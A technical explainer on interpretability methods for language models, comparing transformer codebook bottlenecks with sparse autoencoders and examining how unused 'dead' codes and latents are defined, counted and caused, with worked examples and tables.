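# Dead codes in interpretable transformer codebooks and dead latents in sparse autoencoders

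## Codebook bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

Codebook bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders are methods for breaking a language model's internal activity into pieces that a person can name. Each learns a long list of vectors from data, then describes the model's state at any moment with a few of them. Much of the list can end up unused. Researchers call an unused vector a dead code in a codebook bottleneck and a dead latent in a sparse autoencoder.

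### Activations and superposition

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the residual stream. An activation vector is the list of numbers for one token at one place in the model, such as the residual stream or the output of a head or MLP block. In a model with 410 million parameters, it may have 1,024 entries.

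Single entries of an activation make poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron (an entry of an MLP activation) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and their overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts occur at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, but it is still a hypothesis for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that neurons can mix unrelated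 concepts even when the network has enough neurons for all of them. If superposition does hold, recovering the concepts requires more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is why codebooks and sparse autoencoders both use such long lists of directions.

### The codebook bottleneck

Vector quantization comes from signal processing. Gray's survey *Vector Quantization* describes how engineers used it to compress speech and images. They replace each vector with the closest entry in a list, called the codebook, and transmit only the entry's number. IEEE's *Vector quantization* dates the first practical procedure for designing a codebook to 1980. The procedure assigns every training vector to its nearest entry, moves each entry to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats. The technique entered deep learning mainly through the VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation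 Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). In a VQ-VAE, an encoder network turns an image or a sound clip into vectors, a lookup replaces each vector with the nearest code by Euclidean distance, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from the codes alone.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, moved the lookup into the middle of a transformer. They posted the paper in October 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Take an activation vector *a* and a codebook of *C* codes, each as long as *a*. The bottleneck first computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code,

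$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|},$$

which depends on the angle between the two and ignores their lengths. It then throws *a* away and passes on the plain sum of the *k* most similar codes,

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where *S* is the set of those *k* codes. There are no weights in this sum, so a code is either in at its full size or out. Most of the codebooks hold 10,000 codes, and *k* ranges from 1 to about 100. Since nothing else gets through, the output can take at most "*C* choose *k*" different values. Eight codes out of 10,000 carry at most 91 bits, against 4,096 bits for a 1,024-entry vector stored at a coarse 4 bits per entry.

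The bottleneck goes either on each attention head, just before the head's output is projected into the residual stream, or after the MLP block, before the block's output is added to the stream. In both places it restricts what the component adds without changing what the stream already carries. The largest model in the paper has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so its attention version has 384 codebooks and close to four million codes.

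Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model and fine-tune all its original weights together with the codes. The loss is the next-token loss plus the mean squared error between each codebook's input and output. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so without the second term the codes can grow until training becomes unstable. Only the codes receive this term's gradient, so it pulls them toward the activations without pulling the activations toward them.

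Selecting the top *k* is a problem for gradient descent, which requires the slope of the loss with respect to each number. A tiny change in *a* usually leaves the selection unchanged, which makes the slope zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this by passing gradients through the discrete choice as if it had not happened. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named the method and presented it as a heuristic. The VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. In the transformer version, only the codes that the forward pass selected receive gradient.

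The bottleneck reduces accuracy somewhat. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the 410-million-parameter model predicts the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% of the time with attention codebooks at *k* = 8. An ordinary 160-million-parameter model does about as well as the codebook model.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model as it is. Researchers run a finished model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one place, and train a separate network to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version, which they take from Bricken and colleagues, as

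$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here *x* is the activation, which has *d* entries, and *z* is a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*. The first equation is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly the activation points in a particular direction, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers the result, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions weighted by the entries of *z*. The shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ only shifts the origin. A latent is one position in *z*, together with its encoder row and decoder column. Many papers call it a feature or a neuron.

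The training loss has two terms that pull against each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every decoder column, so Bricken and colleagues fix the columns at unit length. The penalty still depends on the size of the latents as well as their number, so it makes active latents too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

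Two later designs avoid it. Gao and colleagues replace the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and they drop the L1 term. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use the JumpReLU function,

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u\,H(u - \theta),$$

where *H* is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A value above the threshold θ passes through in full, and a value below it becomes zero. Each latent learns its own threshold, and the penalty counts active latents (the L0 norm) instead of adding up their values. That count changes in jumps, so these SAEs need the straight-through estimator too, for the thresholds.

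SAEs can be very wide. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's residual stream.

### One activation through both

Suppose the activation is the two-dimensional vector (4, 3) and each method has learned the same four directions. The codes have length 3, and *k* is 2. In the ReLU SAE, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.5, and we ignore $b_{\text{pre}}$. The TopK SAE has no encoder bias.

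| Unit | Direction | Cosine with (4, 3) | Code added to the sum | Latent, ReLU | Latent, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | (3, 0) | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | (0, 3) | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | none | 0 | 0 |

The codebook selects codes 1 and 2 and outputs (3, 3). The ReLU SAE outputs (3.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Its latents add up to 6, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.1. Both active latents are 0.5 too low because the negative bias that keeps weak matches off also lowers the strong ones. TopK reconstructs (4, 3) exactly, and so would a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 and no bias.

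Doubling the activation to (8, 6) does not change the cosines, so the codebook outputs (3, 3) again. It also outputs (3, 3) for the activation (3, 4). (In the actual models, layer normalization rescales activations before they reach the codebook, so their overall length has already been lost.) The TopK latents are 8 and 6 for (8, 6), and 3 and 4 for (3, 4). With four codes and *k* = 2, the codebook has only six possible outputs, whereas the SAE's output varies continuously with its input.

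### Points, directions and the model underneath

Tamkin and colleagues call their view features-as-points, meaning that a concept corresponds to one fixed vector that is either present or absent. SAEs rely on features-as-directions, where a concept has a direction and the distance along it indicates how strongly the concept is present. Tamkin and colleagues favor points mainly because they find them easier to interpret. With directions, they argue, it is unclear whether a latent value of 0.52 means the concept is present, and whether a higher value means a stronger concept or a more certain one. They also worry that a network could pass information through many weak activations that nobody looks at. This concern was fair for SAEs with an L1 penalty, the standard design in 2023, but it applies less to TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which set weak activations to exactly zero.

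Many concepts come in degrees, which makes them hard to represent as points. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a network could use several codes at once or assign separate codes to different shades of a concept. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports something like the second option, in which a codebook for film reviews assigns the word "entertainment" to one code in a negative review and another in a positive review.

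A second difference is that an SAE describes the model people already use, while a codebook describes a new model, fine-tuned to work through its codes. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a drawback. When they froze the original weights and trained only the codes on the next-token loss, accuracy on the Wikipedia data fell from about 46% to 31%. It fell to 28% when they trained the codes only to reconstruct activations, which is the closest of their experiments to an SAE. The rest of the network seems to need to adapt to such a coarse bottleneck.

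Adapting the network has its own risk. Before settling on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but found that the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four concepts, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token.

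- If the neuron fires on A alone, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.

In the toy case, next-token loss favors a neuron that responds to several features. A codebook model with *k* = 1 is trained on the same loss, so it seems to face the same pressure, but the evidence from Tamkin and colleagues is mixed. They trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, and codes picked out individual states with 97.1% precision on average, against 70.5% for the best neurons. In the later layers, however, more states shared a code, and those states tended to have similar next tokens, which is roughly what the toy case would predict. SAEs are trained on squared error instead,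 and Bricken and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem.

The distinction between methods that change the model and methods that leave it frozen is less sharp than it was in 2023. Barez and colleagues report newer work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed SAE, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of the SAE's directions.

In the standard setups, whatever an attention head or MLP block contributes has to go through the selected codes. With an SAE, the next layer still reads the original activation, including everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, unless a researcher substitutes the reconstruction as a test. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. In normal use, the model keeps whatever the SAE misses, so the loss doesn't rise, and this limits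 what anyone can infer from an unused latent.

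## What counts as a dead code or a dead latent, and how many there are

Whether a unit is dead depends on the data it is tested on. Unit *i* is active on $m_i$ of the *N* tokens run through the model. A code is active on a token if it ranks among the *k* most similar codes, and a latent is active if its entry in *z* is above zero. The unit is dead if $m_i = 0$, and utilization is the fraction of units with $m_i > 0$. Researchers differ on how large *N* should be, whether to count during or after training, and sometimes whether the cutoff should be zero.

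### Windows and thresholds

Tamkin and colleagues count a code as dead if, after training, it never activates on an evaluation set of 10,240 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 1.31 million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They also count dead latents at the end of training, but over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues adopted the same 10-million-token figure.

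Counts during training are used to identify units for repair. Because the weights are still changing, a unit can become inactive for a while and recover without help. Ghost gradients, a method that sends a training signal to dead latents, counts a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without activation. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which fits a codebook to a language model's hidden states, counts a code as dead if it receives no assignments during a fixed "patience" window.

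Other codebook papers use a running average instead of a window. *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives each code a usage score *u*. After every batch, the score becomes γ*u* + (1 − γ)*n*, where *n* is the number of times the code was used in that batch and γ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. The code is dead when *u* drops below a threshold. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, a code that starts with a score of 1 and is never used again would be dead after about 460 batches.

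With a threshold above zero, a code can also count as dead while it is still in use. *Selftok* (2025) describes an image tokenizer with 32,768 codes and counts a code as dead if its average usage falls below 0.0125 divided by the number of codes. That is one eightieth of the usage each code would have if all were used equally, or about one selection in 2.6 million.

Some papers seem to use two cutoffs. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) compares image codebooks and reports utilization and the dead rate separately. The most conventional method has 41% utilization and 52% dead codes, and the paper's own method has 71% and 9%. Neither pair adds up to 100%, and a fifth of the codebook in the paper's own method is neither utilized nor dead, so the two measures must use different rules.

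### Rare units that look dead

Suppose a concept turns up at random on one token in 5 million, and a unit responds to that concept and nothing else. If *p* is the concept's frequency, the chance that a sample of *N* tokens contains no instance of it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

In the evaluation set of Tamkin and colleagues, *pN* is 0.26, so there is a 77% chance that the unit never fires and is counted as dead, even though it works perfectly.

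| Window | Chance of missing a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens | Rarest concept with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 million tokens (Tamkin and colleagues) | 77% | one token in 440,000 |
| 2 million tokens (ghost gradients) | 67% | one token in 670,000 |
| 10 million tokens (Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues) | 14% | one token in 3.3 million |

The last column can also be read in reverse. If a unit stays silent for 10 million tokens, we can be fairly confident that it fires less than once in 3.3 million tokens, but not that it never fires.

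These figures are optimistic because they treat every token as an independent draw, while real concepts come in clumps. Tamkin and colleagues look for topic codes by selecting those active on more than half the tokens of some sequence, and such a code may then be inactive for thousands of sequences. If the concept in the example comes in runs of ten tokens at the same average frequency, there is one run per 50 million tokens, and the chance of missing it in a 10-million-token sample rises from 14% to 82%. The number of separate documents in the sample therefore matters as well as the number of tokens.

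Dead codes are mostly easy to tell from rare ones in artificial data, because researchers know how rare each concept is. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on TokFSM, a 100-state machine in which each state has ten equally likely successors. The evaluation set contains about 655,000 states, so an average state occurs some 6,500 times and an average permitted pair of successive states some 650 times. A code for either would almost certainly appear. Only a code for a long and specific history of states could be mistaken for dead.

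In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a similar check for SAEs. They generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, which they call features, and give the rarest a base probability of one in 2,000. A latent that tracked even that feature would fire about 500 times in the million samples they use to count dead latents. Yet when they trained two variants of the TopK design to use only 15 latents per sample, some latents did not fire in those million samples. These latents were not entirely dead, but they fired far too seldom to be tracking any of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. A very low firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a latent has found a rare concept.

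### Ultralow-density, always-active and duplicate units

Bricken and colleagues found latents of this kind in their SAEs on a one-layer language model. When they plotted how often each latent fired, they saw two separate groups. They called the group that fired less often the ultralow-density cluster. In their main SAE, this cluster made up about 7% of the latents, and another 4% were dead.

A replication on another one-layer model found a much larger cluster. About 60% of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and none were truly dead. The rare latents looked uninterpretable, and the reconstruction preserved 92% of the model's performance with them and 91% without them. Almost all of them had nearly the same encoder direction, and a second SAE trained from a different random start learned the same direction. It is still uncertain why the cluster forms, but one guess is that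 its latents are gradually dying.

A latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens is active about 500 times in a 10-million-token window, so it counts as live under every definition above. By a strict count, the replication's SAE had 100% utilization, although about 40% of its latents accounted for nearly all activations.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses "dead" for a small set of features that activate on every example and leave the rest of the dictionary underused, which reverses the usual meaning. Always-active units are live, but they can occur alongside dead ones because they leave less activity for the other units. In a codebook, a code selected on every token adds the same vector each time, so it acts as a constant offset, and with *k* = 8 it leaves seven places for codes that vary. An always-active latent can still carry information through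 the size of its activation. Gao and colleagues saw many very dense latents in a small SAE with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512.

Duplicates also inflate the live count, because two latents can both fire regularly and represent the same thing. Duplication is easy to measure when the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to its own, then divide the number of distinct features matched by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents match 3,072 distinct features, this "uniqueness" score is 0.75.

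Real language models have no such answer key, so researchers compare the learned vectors with one another. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports the average cosine similarity between pairs of codes for several codebooks. For the language model RoBERTa, the average is 0.58 on a dataset of toxic comments, 0.75 on film reviews and 0.91 on news articles. The 0.91 could reflect heavy duplication, but it could also arise because activations in language models often share a large common component, which makes all the codes point roughly the same way even if the differences between them matter.

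### Live codes

The most detailed count for a codebook bottleneck comes from TokFSM. The model has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP block. Each head and each MLP block has its own codebook of 10,000 codes, for a total of 20 codebooks. With *k* = 1, Tamkin and colleagues found the following numbers of live codes.

| Layer | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | MLP | Live share of the layer's 50,000 codes |
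|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 | 5.5% |

In total, 13,855 of the 200,000 codes are live, or about 7%. The number of live codes per codebook ranges from 11 in the first MLP block, where codes respond to individual tokens, to 3,071 in one attention head of the third layer. Half of the codebooks use fewer than 4% of their codes.

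The 7% figure is weak evidence of what is typical for codebook models, because the task is tiny and this is the weakest of the codebook models that Tamkin and colleagues compare on it. The sequences it generates follow the machine's rules at 64% of steps, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. A version with 20,000 codes per codebook and *k* = 128 reaches 96%, but the paper gives no live counts for it.

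It also gives none for the models trained on natural language. For a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues plot how often the bottleneck selects each code, in descending order. The curve roughly follows a power law, as word frequencies in a language do, with a few codes active extremely often and many hardly at all.

With a curve like that, the number of live codes depends heavily on sample size. Suppose each of 10,000 codes has a frequency inversely proportional to the square of its rank, and *k* is 1. About 1,500 codes would appear in 1.31 million tokens and about 4,200 in ten times as many, although none of the 10,000 is strictly dead.

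The paper gives neither a count nor a curve for the larger model, which was trained on Wikipedia articles. The weights of its attention version are public on Hugging Face, as taufeeque's *pythia410m_wikitext_attn_codebook_model*, so other researchers could count its dead codes.

The closest figures for natural language come from *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Its codebooks have only 400 codes and sit outside the language model, as an SAE does, so they are an imperfect substitute. The paper measures codebook use by perplexity,

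$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all selections that go to code *i*. If a codebook uses 50 codes equally often, its perplexity is 50. If it uses four codes but one of them takes 97% of the selections and the others 1% each, utilization is 100% and perplexity is only 1.2. In the chosen setting, perplexity is about 210 on film reviews and 164 on toxic comments. Perplexity can never exceed the number of live codes, so at least 53% and 41% of the codes were live.

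The number of codes used can be much larger than the perplexity. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) measures both across 1.15 million tokens for a model that turns telescope data into codes. Image patches that overlap a galaxy or other source use 237 of 4,375 codes, with a perplexity of 28. Patches of empty sky use more codes, 356, but their perplexity is only 5 because a few codes account for most of the patches. For spectra, the model has a separate codebook and uses all 1,024 of its codes, with a perplexity of 934.

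The astronomy paper also tests estimating the number of live codes from the lengths of the code vectors, without running the model on any data. This method estimates that 23% of the image codes are in use, but the share measured on data is at most 14%, even assuming that the source and sky patches have no codes in common. The estimate is too high because rarely used codes still receive some gradient and keep their length, so live codes have to be counted on data.

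A codebook can use nearly all of its codes. *ENSEMBITS* (2026) describes one for protein structures that uses 2,045 of its 2,048 codes, and its most popular code occurs only 4.3 times as often as the average. The training procedure restarts dead codes. However, proteins, spectra and images are very different from language, so these figures are weak evidence of how many codes a transformer would use on ordinary text.

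### Live latents

For SAEs, the figures come from much larger models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different widths on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The share of dead latents rises steeply with width, but so does the number of live ones. The third SAE is eight times as wide as the second and has about 4.3 times as many live latents.

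Part of the rise may come from how dead latents are counted. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a sample of 10 million tokens contains at most 3 billion activations. Spread evenly, that is up to 2,900 per latent in the smallest SAE and only about 90 in the largest. With the sample size fixed, a working latent is therefore more likely to be counted as dead in a larger SAE, especially if the added latents respond to rarer concepts. Counting again over 100 million tokens would show how many of the 22 million apparently dead latents are just rarely active.

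The TokFSM count covers 1.31 million selections across 10,000 codes, an average of 131 per code. By the same arithmetic as before, it is about as strict as the count for the largest SAE, even though the TokFSM window is much shorter.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. When they used a particular initialization and AuxK, a loss that trains dead latents on the SAE's errors, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the SAE of Templeton and colleagues, which has twice as many latents in total. The comparison is loose because the language models and SAE designs differ, but both teams used the same 10-million-token definition of a dead latent.

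On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the number of dead latents depended on the SAE's design. The two TopK variants had more dead latents when they could use only a few latents per sample, even with an auxiliary loss. SAEs that choose latents one at a time, each explaining what the previous ones did not, had no dead latents in any setting.

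## Why codes in a codebook go unused

Training a codebook is a kind of clustering, in which each code becomes the center of a group of activations. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes learning a VQ-VAE's codebook as solving a k-means problem (the standard form of clustering) while the encoder is still changing the data. A code can therefore go unused because it was initialized poorly or because the data moved away from it.

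### Only selected codes move

Most research on unused codes concerns image and audio models, which usually match each activation to the single nearest code by Euclidean distance. After each batch, training moves every selected code *c* part of the way toward $\bar{x}$, the average of the activations that selected it:

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta(\bar{x} - c).$$

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. A code that no activation selects has no average to move toward. Its gradient is exactly zero, so it stays where it is.

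Take the four activations (4, 0), (4, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 4), three codes, and η = 0.5.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, −2) | 6 |
| After update 1 | (3, 0.5) | (0.5, 3) | (−2, −2) | 2.25 |
| After update 2 | (3.5, 0.75) | (0.75, 3.5) | (−2, −2) | 1.31 |

Code 1 is nearest to the first two activations, whose average is (4, 1), and code 2 is nearest to the other two, whose average is (1, 4). Each update moves these codes halfway to their averages. Code 3 is never nearest to any activation, so it doesn't move. Over two updates, its squared distance from (4, 0) stays at 40, while code 1's falls from 4 to 0.81.

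If training continues, codes 1 and 2 settle on the averages of their assigned points and the error levels off at 1. Three codes could reach 0.5, for example with one at (4, 0), one at (4, 2) and one at (1, 4). Gradient descent doesn't find this arrangement because moving code 3 slightly in any direction leaves the error unchanged.

*Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) describes a "rich getting richer" effect, in which codes near the data receive more training signal and so move even closer to it. However, the paper also says that the underlying cause of codebook collapse is not fully understood.

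The starting positions of codes can alone leave most of a codebook unused. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew activations at random from one disk and codes from another, then matched them without any training. Only 2% of the codes were used when the disks were far apart, but all were used when the disks coincided. When the disks shared a center but the codes' disk was larger, utilization fell to 61% in one case and 45% in another, because activations were matched to codes nearer the edge of the data instead of those farther outside it. When the codes were packed too tightly, utilization stayed above 93% but the error increased.

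### Codes left behind by a changing network

Code 3 was never in use. A code that was in use can also die, because the layers that produce the activations train at the same time as the codebook.

Suppose that after the second update, a change in those layers moves all four activations 5 units to the right, to (9, 0), (9, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 4). Code 1, at (3.5, 0.75), is now the nearest code to all four. Code 2 had half the activations before the shift and now has none. At the next update, code 1 moves toward the new average, increasing its advantage over code 2. Code 2 stays where it is, and will be selected again only if the activations move back or code 1 moves away.

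Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, work through the general case. They start from a perfect k-means solution, with every code at the average of its own activations. With a frozen encoder, this would be a stable arrangement. Now let the encoder train on one input at a time:

1. The first input updates its own code and the encoder's weights.
2. The new weights also shift the encoder's output for a second input, by roughly $J\,\Delta\theta$, where Δθ is the change in the weights and *J* holds the slopes of that output with respect to each weight.
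3. The second input's code has not moved. If the shift carries the output closer to some other code, the old code misses this update as well.

Rarely used codes are the most exposed. If a group of activations moves by a distance *v* at every update, and its code is selected on a fraction *p* of the updates, the code trails the group by about

$$\frac{v}{p\,\eta}.$$

With *v* = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a code used at every update trails its activations by 0.1. A code used at one update in 50 would trail by 5, but another code would probably take over its activations long before the gap grew that large.

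Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) had made much the same diagnosis in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, calling the problem internal codebook covariate shift. They put a codebook of 1,024 codes halfway through ResNet18, an image classifier, and initialized it with k-means so that every code was in use. After one training update, fewer than half the codes were still active, and within 16 updates the share was approaching 1%. But elsewhere the paper reports 81% active codes for what looks like the same setup, compared with 7% when the codes are initialized randomly. The near-total collapse may therefore depend on the training settings or on how much data is used to count active codes.

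Lu and colleagues infer from their analysis that larger batches should help, because more codes then receive an update before the encoder has changed much. When they trained an image autoencoder with 64 codes at several batch sizes, reconstruction quality improved with batch size, though this is only indirect evidence about dead codes. Their further claim that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead codes seems too strong, because a larger batch helps only codes that some activation would select. In the worked example, every update used all four activations, and code 3 still received nothing.

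*Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that codes lag behind the encoder. They trained a speech recognizer with a codebook in the middle. Raising the codebook's learning rate to about ten times that of the rest of the network increased the codebook's perplexity from 16.5 to 151. Periodically re-clustering recent activations, at the ordinary learning rate, increased it to 393. Both changes let the codes catch up with the encoder, although re-clustering also rescues badly initialized codes.

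Researchers disagree about which cause is fundamental. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (Chang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) names sparse gradients as the primary cause, while Lu and colleagues name the changing encoder. I think the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

A code that starts well placed dies only when gradients are sparse and the encoder is also changing. If the activations are frozen, the code keeps its share of the data despite sparse gradients. If every code received gradient, the whole codebook could follow a changing encoder. For a poorly placed code like code 3, sparse gradients alone are enough to leave it unused.

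One of Lu and colleagues' own results also suggests that a changing encoder doesn't have to cause collapse. On images of faces, a baseline that updates codes by moving averages used all of its codes at every codebook size they tried, while another baseline used 3% of 1,024 codes. Moving averages don't update unselected codes either, so they may just let the selected codes keep pace with the encoder.

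### Long codes and shrinking codes

Under Euclidean matching, a code's length also affects whether it wins. The squared distance between an activation *x* and a code *c* is

$$|x - c|^2 = |x|^2 - 2\,x \cdot c + |c|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every code, so the nearest code is the one with the smallest $|c|^2 - 2\,x \cdot c$. When codes are much longer than activations, $|c|^2$ dominates and the shortest code tends to be nearest, whatever its direction. For example, with codes (6, 0) and (0, 2), the activation (4, 0) is nearer to (6, 0), which points the same way. The activation (1, 0) also points that way, but it is nearer to (0, 2), with a squared distance of 5 instead of 25.

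Łańcucki and colleagues found that codebook usage was highest when codes had smaller norms than the encoder's outputs. To keep codes and outputs in proportion, they tried batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch. On its own, it barely changed perplexity, which is higher when more codes are used evenly, in the speech model (16 to 16.5) and lowered it in a handwriting model (322 to 260). Codes can go unused because their norms are poorly scaled, but that doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these two models.

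Length matters in a different way when training updates codes by moving averages, an alternative that van den Oord and colleagues describe in the appendix of their VQ-VAE paper. For each code, van den Oord and colleagues keep a running count *N* and a running sum *m* of the activations that select it:

$$N \leftarrow \gamma N + (1-\gamma)\,n, \qquad m \leftarrow \gamma m + (1-\gamma)\sum_j x_j, \qquad c = \frac{m}{N}.$$

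Here, *n* counts the code's selections in the current batch and γ is the decay rate. *Flow-Matching-Based Protein Structure Tokenizer Made Efficient and Easy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that unused codes shrink toward zero under moving-average updates. The equations above don't produce this effect, because when *n* is 0, *N* and *m* shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

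The likely cause is a small constant ε that many programs add to the count to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. An audio model implementation on Hugging Face does this, which makes the code vector roughly *m*/(*N* + ε). If *N* starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.00001, an unused code loses half its length after about 1,150 updates and 99% of it after about 1,600. The vector quantizer in MMSelfSup, a library for training image models, avoids the problem by keeping codes at unit length and leaving unused ones unchanged.

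Shrinkage begins only once a code is unused, so it is more a symptom than a cause. It may not make recovery harder. In the worked example, codes 1 and 2 would still be chosen over a code at the origin, but that code would be closer to the data than code 3 is at (−2, −2). Where the live codes are too long, a shrunken code could be chosen again. But all the shrunken codes end up in nearly the same spot, so most of them would probably stay unused.

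### What carries over to a transformer codebook

The codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues differ from these models in their cosine matching, normalized activations, multiple codes per token and language-modeling loss.

Starvation carries over directly, because only selected codes receive gradient. With cosine matching, a code is badly placed if it points away from the activations. Code 3 in the worked example points away from all four, so it would go unselected under cosine matching too.

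Having more dimensions probably makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 codes start in random directions. For an activation with 1,024 entries, the size of an MLP block's output in the 410-million-parameter model, the best-matching code has a cosine of only about 0.12. For the 64 entries of an attention head, it is about 0.45. Once training has turned one code to a cosine of 0.6 with a common group of activations, no code still near its starting direction is likely to match that group better. Results from image models are consistent with this. Chang and colleagues list a tokenizer that uses 97% of its 16,384 codes when each has 8 entries, and 0.29% when each has 256.

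Selecting several codes per token spreads the gradient across more codes, since a code can be selected without being the best match, but some codes may still never be selected. With *k* = 2, all four activations in the example would select codes 1 and 2, and code 3 would still receive no gradient. The reconstruction loss also pushes all *k* selected codes in the same direction, toward the part of the activation their sum missed, which could make the same codes more likely to be selected together again.

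The changing network is probably a problem for transformer codebooks too, but this is an inference from image and speech models. The language-modeling loss changes the activations throughout fine-tuning. A VQ-VAE has a loss term that keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes, but Tamkin and colleagues use no such term. Their models also have codebooks in every layer, so changing the codes in one layer alters the activations in all the layers above. Those activations would shift even if the original weights were frozen.

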